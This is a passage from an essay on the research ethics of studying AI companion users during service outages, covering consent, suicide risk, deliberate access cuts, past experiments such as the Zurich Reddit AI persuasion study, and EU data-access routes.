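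Many users later delete their posts. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, found that users had deleted about 48 percent of posts on three advice forums and 32 percent on a group of forums mostly about mental health, usually within days. Archives often keep copies of deleted posts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues left out posts that were marked as deleted or removed or that had no text, which removed more than 60 percent of their collection. Excluding such posts respects people who changed their minds, but it may also remove the most desperate ones from the evidence.

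Most of the 30 people Reagle interviewed were not very worried about surviving copies of deleted posts, as long as nobody could easily trace the copies to them. But only about 7 percent of the people he contacted replied, and the most worried may not have. A reasonable compromise is to count a deleted post in the hourly total but destroy its text.

Researchers usually can't tell which posts come from children. About 84 percent of the posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept came from the main Character.AI forum, and the service let minors have open-ended chats until November 2025. Some of the people posting must have been teenagers who were too young to consent to research and whose parents didn't know about their companion. Counting their posts in a total does these teenagers little harm, but quoting the posts is much harder to justify.

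Small support communities need more protection than large forums. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper based on posts from a schizophrenia forum. The researchers had ethics approval and anonymised the data, but they hadn't asked the moderators for permission, as the forum required. They retracted the paper after members objected.

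The moderators then created a tag that members could display to opt out of research, but nobody used it. Perhaps few members objected once someone had asked the moderators, or perhaps people with paranoia didn't want to draw attention to themselves with a tag. Hourly totals without quotations seem acceptable for a large companion forum, but researchers studying a community of a few hundred people mourning their companions should ask the moderators and accept a refusal.

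### Contacting users during an outage

Jahrami and colleagues were able to survey people during the 2021 Meta outage because they had already begun a study. An ethics committee at Bahrain's health ministry had approved it, and participants had given written consent online. They could leave at any time and were not paid. Each participant created an anonymous code, which let the researchers match answers from before and during the outage without using names.

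An ethics committee cannot properly review a study during a two-hour outage, so researchers have to plan before one begins. Recruiting strangers during the outage would also produce little data. Reddit allowed Reagle to send users only one message every 40 seconds. At that rate, a researcher could send 180 messages in two hours, and a 7 percent response rate would yield about 13 replies.

Consent is less reliable from someone who has just lost a confidant. A user who fears that her companion is gone for good may think that the researcher works for the company, or that answering will help bring the companion back. One of the first people Reagle contacted wondered whether he was stalking users through their posting history, and another was 17. It is better to recruit adults before an outage and ask whether they would accept questions during one. The first message during the outage should state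 that the researchers have no connection with the company and can't restore the service.

The Bahrain team excluded anyone with a diagnosed neuropsychiatric disorder. That was cautious, but the same rule in a companion study would exclude many of the people an outage might hurt most. A researcher could include them with a doctor's involvement and a short questionnaire, or leave them out and state that the results don't apply to them.

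### What researchers owe someone who may be suicidal

The duty to act depends on whether the researcher can still help. If a post is two years old, a message from a stranger is unlikely to help and may frighten the person who posted. If, during an outage, a researcher reads a post describing a plan to die that night, collecting it as data and doing nothing else would be indefensible. The researcher should alert the moderators, use the platform's reporting tool, and contact the emergency services if the post reveals where the person is.

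Software can't make this decision alone. Suicidal intent is rarer than ordinary distress, so false alarms are an even bigger problem. If one post in 1,000 expressed suicidal intent and a classifier was right 90 percent of the time, more than 99 percent of its automatic warnings would go to the wrong person. A trained person has to read the flagged posts, which is possible only if the team has arranged it before the outage.

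A team that surveys users has a stronger duty to them because it has asked them how they feel. If the questionnaire asks about suicidal thoughts, someone qualified must be available to respond whenever participants are answering it, even at midnight. Every participant should see a crisis line number, whatever they answer. The team should also tell participants beforehand under what circumstances it would break confidentiality.

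An anonymous code like the one used in Bahrain would prevent the team from finding a participant in danger. It would be safer for a clinician outside the research team to hold the contact details. Researchers should accept that any help may reduce the distress they are trying to measure, and record when they intervened.

### Cutting access on purpose

Facebook reportedly made its Android app crash for hours at a time, secretly and on purpose, to see when people would abandon it. The Next Web's *Facebook and Google can’t play nice* (2016) quotes a report of the test, based on one person familiar with it. According to Griffin's *Facebook app was intentionally broken but users still kept visiting social network* (2016), Facebook was preparing in case Google stopped it from offering its app on Android phones. People reportedly kept visiting the social network anyway.

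Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014, altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. Facebook hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group, some negative posts from another, and randomly chosen posts from control groups. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and four more negative words per ten thousand.

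Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its review rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the American rules for research on human subjects, but he was concerned that its practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies two main criticisms, that people had agreed only to the standard terms of service and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. A study of AI companions could likewise lack informed consent and outside review if a company cut off its users and then gave the data to a university.

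The University of Zurich experiment went through an ethics committee. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite challenges to their opinions. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported more than 1,700 comments, including some in which the AI posed as a rape survivor or a worker at a domestic violence shelter. For some replies, another model inferred the user's age, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* showed that the researchers had falsely told that model the users had given informed consent.

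The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to The Decoder, the moderators complained that the team had moved towards personalised messages without further review. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The information scientist Casey Fiesler disagreed, calling the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen". The university later promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

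The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports AI replies to 1,061 posts but analyses only 478 of the posts, because the other 583 had since disappeared. The people who wrote those 583 had still taken part in an experiment without knowing it, as had anyone else who read the AI's comments. Profiling posters to personalise the replies also achieved very little. Personalised replies changed the poster's mind 18.0 percent of the time, compared with 16.8 percent for replies without personal information, a difference well within the margin of error.

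In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst explains when researchers may study people without their consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth having. Researchers must tell participants about the study as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. To study a community, they also need the agreement of whoever is responsible for it, such as a forum's moderators.

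A company might argue that secretly cutting service for 20 minutes is an acceptable risk because users already face short outages in daily life, as Character.AI's users often did. But where outages are that frequent, a secret cut is unnecessary, since the company can wait for the next outage. A longer cut is harder to justify because it could leave someone without the companion during the kind of crisis it usually helps them through.

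Companies already experiment with smaller losses than a full outage. Do and colleagues report that Chai experimentally limited users' visible chat history to the most recent 14 days. Users objected, saying they revisited and resumed older conversations.

### Planned cuts that might be acceptable

Randomly scheduled maintenance is the easiest kind of planned outage to justify. If a company has to take its servers down for an hour anyway, it can randomly choose which users lose access on Tuesday and which on Wednesday. Nobody loses more time than they otherwise would, and Wednesday's group serves as a comparison on Tuesday. The engineers should record how long the work requires before the researchers become involved, so that nobody extends the outage to get better data.

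Users should know that the company schedules maintenance windows at random and studies the effects, and they should be able to keep their data out of the study. They should also be told in advance when their own window will be. Because a warning can reduce feelings of loss, the results would understate the effect of a sudden outage. This is acceptable, since accidental outages can supply evidence about sudden loss. Researchers could still learn something about suddenness by giving some people a day's notice and others a week's.

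Researchers need explicit consent to cut off people's access without warning. In an opt-in trial, for example, people could agree to lose access on an undisclosed date and ask for it back at any time. Such a trial should exclude minors, anyone with recent suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and anyone who uses the companion to get through a crisis. It should also exclude people who need a chatbot to communicate, such as a stroke patient who uses ChatGPT to write to his family. These exclusions will leave some of the most dependent users out of the results.

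Paying people to stay off a companion service creates a conflict between ethics and measurement. A large payment would attract people who badly need their companion and make an early return stronger evidence of dependence, but it would also pressure people in distress to keep abstaining. It would be better to pay participants mainly for answering the questions, whether or not they stay off the service, and offer only a small bonus for abstaining. Researchers would then have weaker evidence of dependence, but fewer people would endure distress for the money.

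### How others could misuse the results

A company could use reactions to an outage to find its most dependent customers. If one user tries to log in twice during an outage and another tries 60 times, the second may be the one who most needs help, but a sales department might see someone who would accept a higher price or pay for priority access. Facebook's reported crash test had a similar commercial purpose, since it would have shown the company how much inconvenience people would tolerate. A company that studies outages should keep records of individual reactions away from its pricing and marketing staff and delete them when the analysis is complete. Otherwise the records could pass to a new owner with the user accounts, as might happen in a sale like Character.AI's.

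Published results can also hurt the people they describe. A headline about "chatbot addicts" would leave out the users who barely noticed the outage and might bring outsiders to the forum to mock the rest. Do and colleagues worry that their research could attract outside attention to conversations meant for peers. Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting how many people showed no reaction and not naming small communities. They should also avoid the word "addiction" unless they have measured impaired control and harm.

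Companies that control the data can publish an outage study that makes their product look harmless and withhold one that doesn't. An outside group should therefore hold the analysis plan and have the right to publish the results.

### Legal routes to company data

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but few companion services meet this definition. The research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to mental wellbeing, so a study of dependence could qualify.

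The size of the service is the first obstacle. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in 2025, which is less than half the threshold even if all of them lived in the EU. The Act also defines an online platform as a service that spreads information to the public at its users' request. Character.AI might meet that definition because users share the characters they create, but a private conversation with Replika probably doesn't.

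Researchers have a better chance of getting data on companions inside a very large platform, such as Meta's AI characters on Instagram. ChatGPT is a harder case. Its search function could bring it under the rules for search engines, but that wouldn't necessarily give researchers access to logs of private conversations.

Under European data protection law, people in the EU can request a copy of the personal data that a companion service of any size holds about them and then donate it to researchers. The copy should show when they talked to the companion before and after an outage, and it might include failed attempts to log in. Donors would be a self-selected group, and their chats might contain secrets about relatives who never agreed to take part. Message times would be enough for most outage studies, so donors could delete the text before sending the file.
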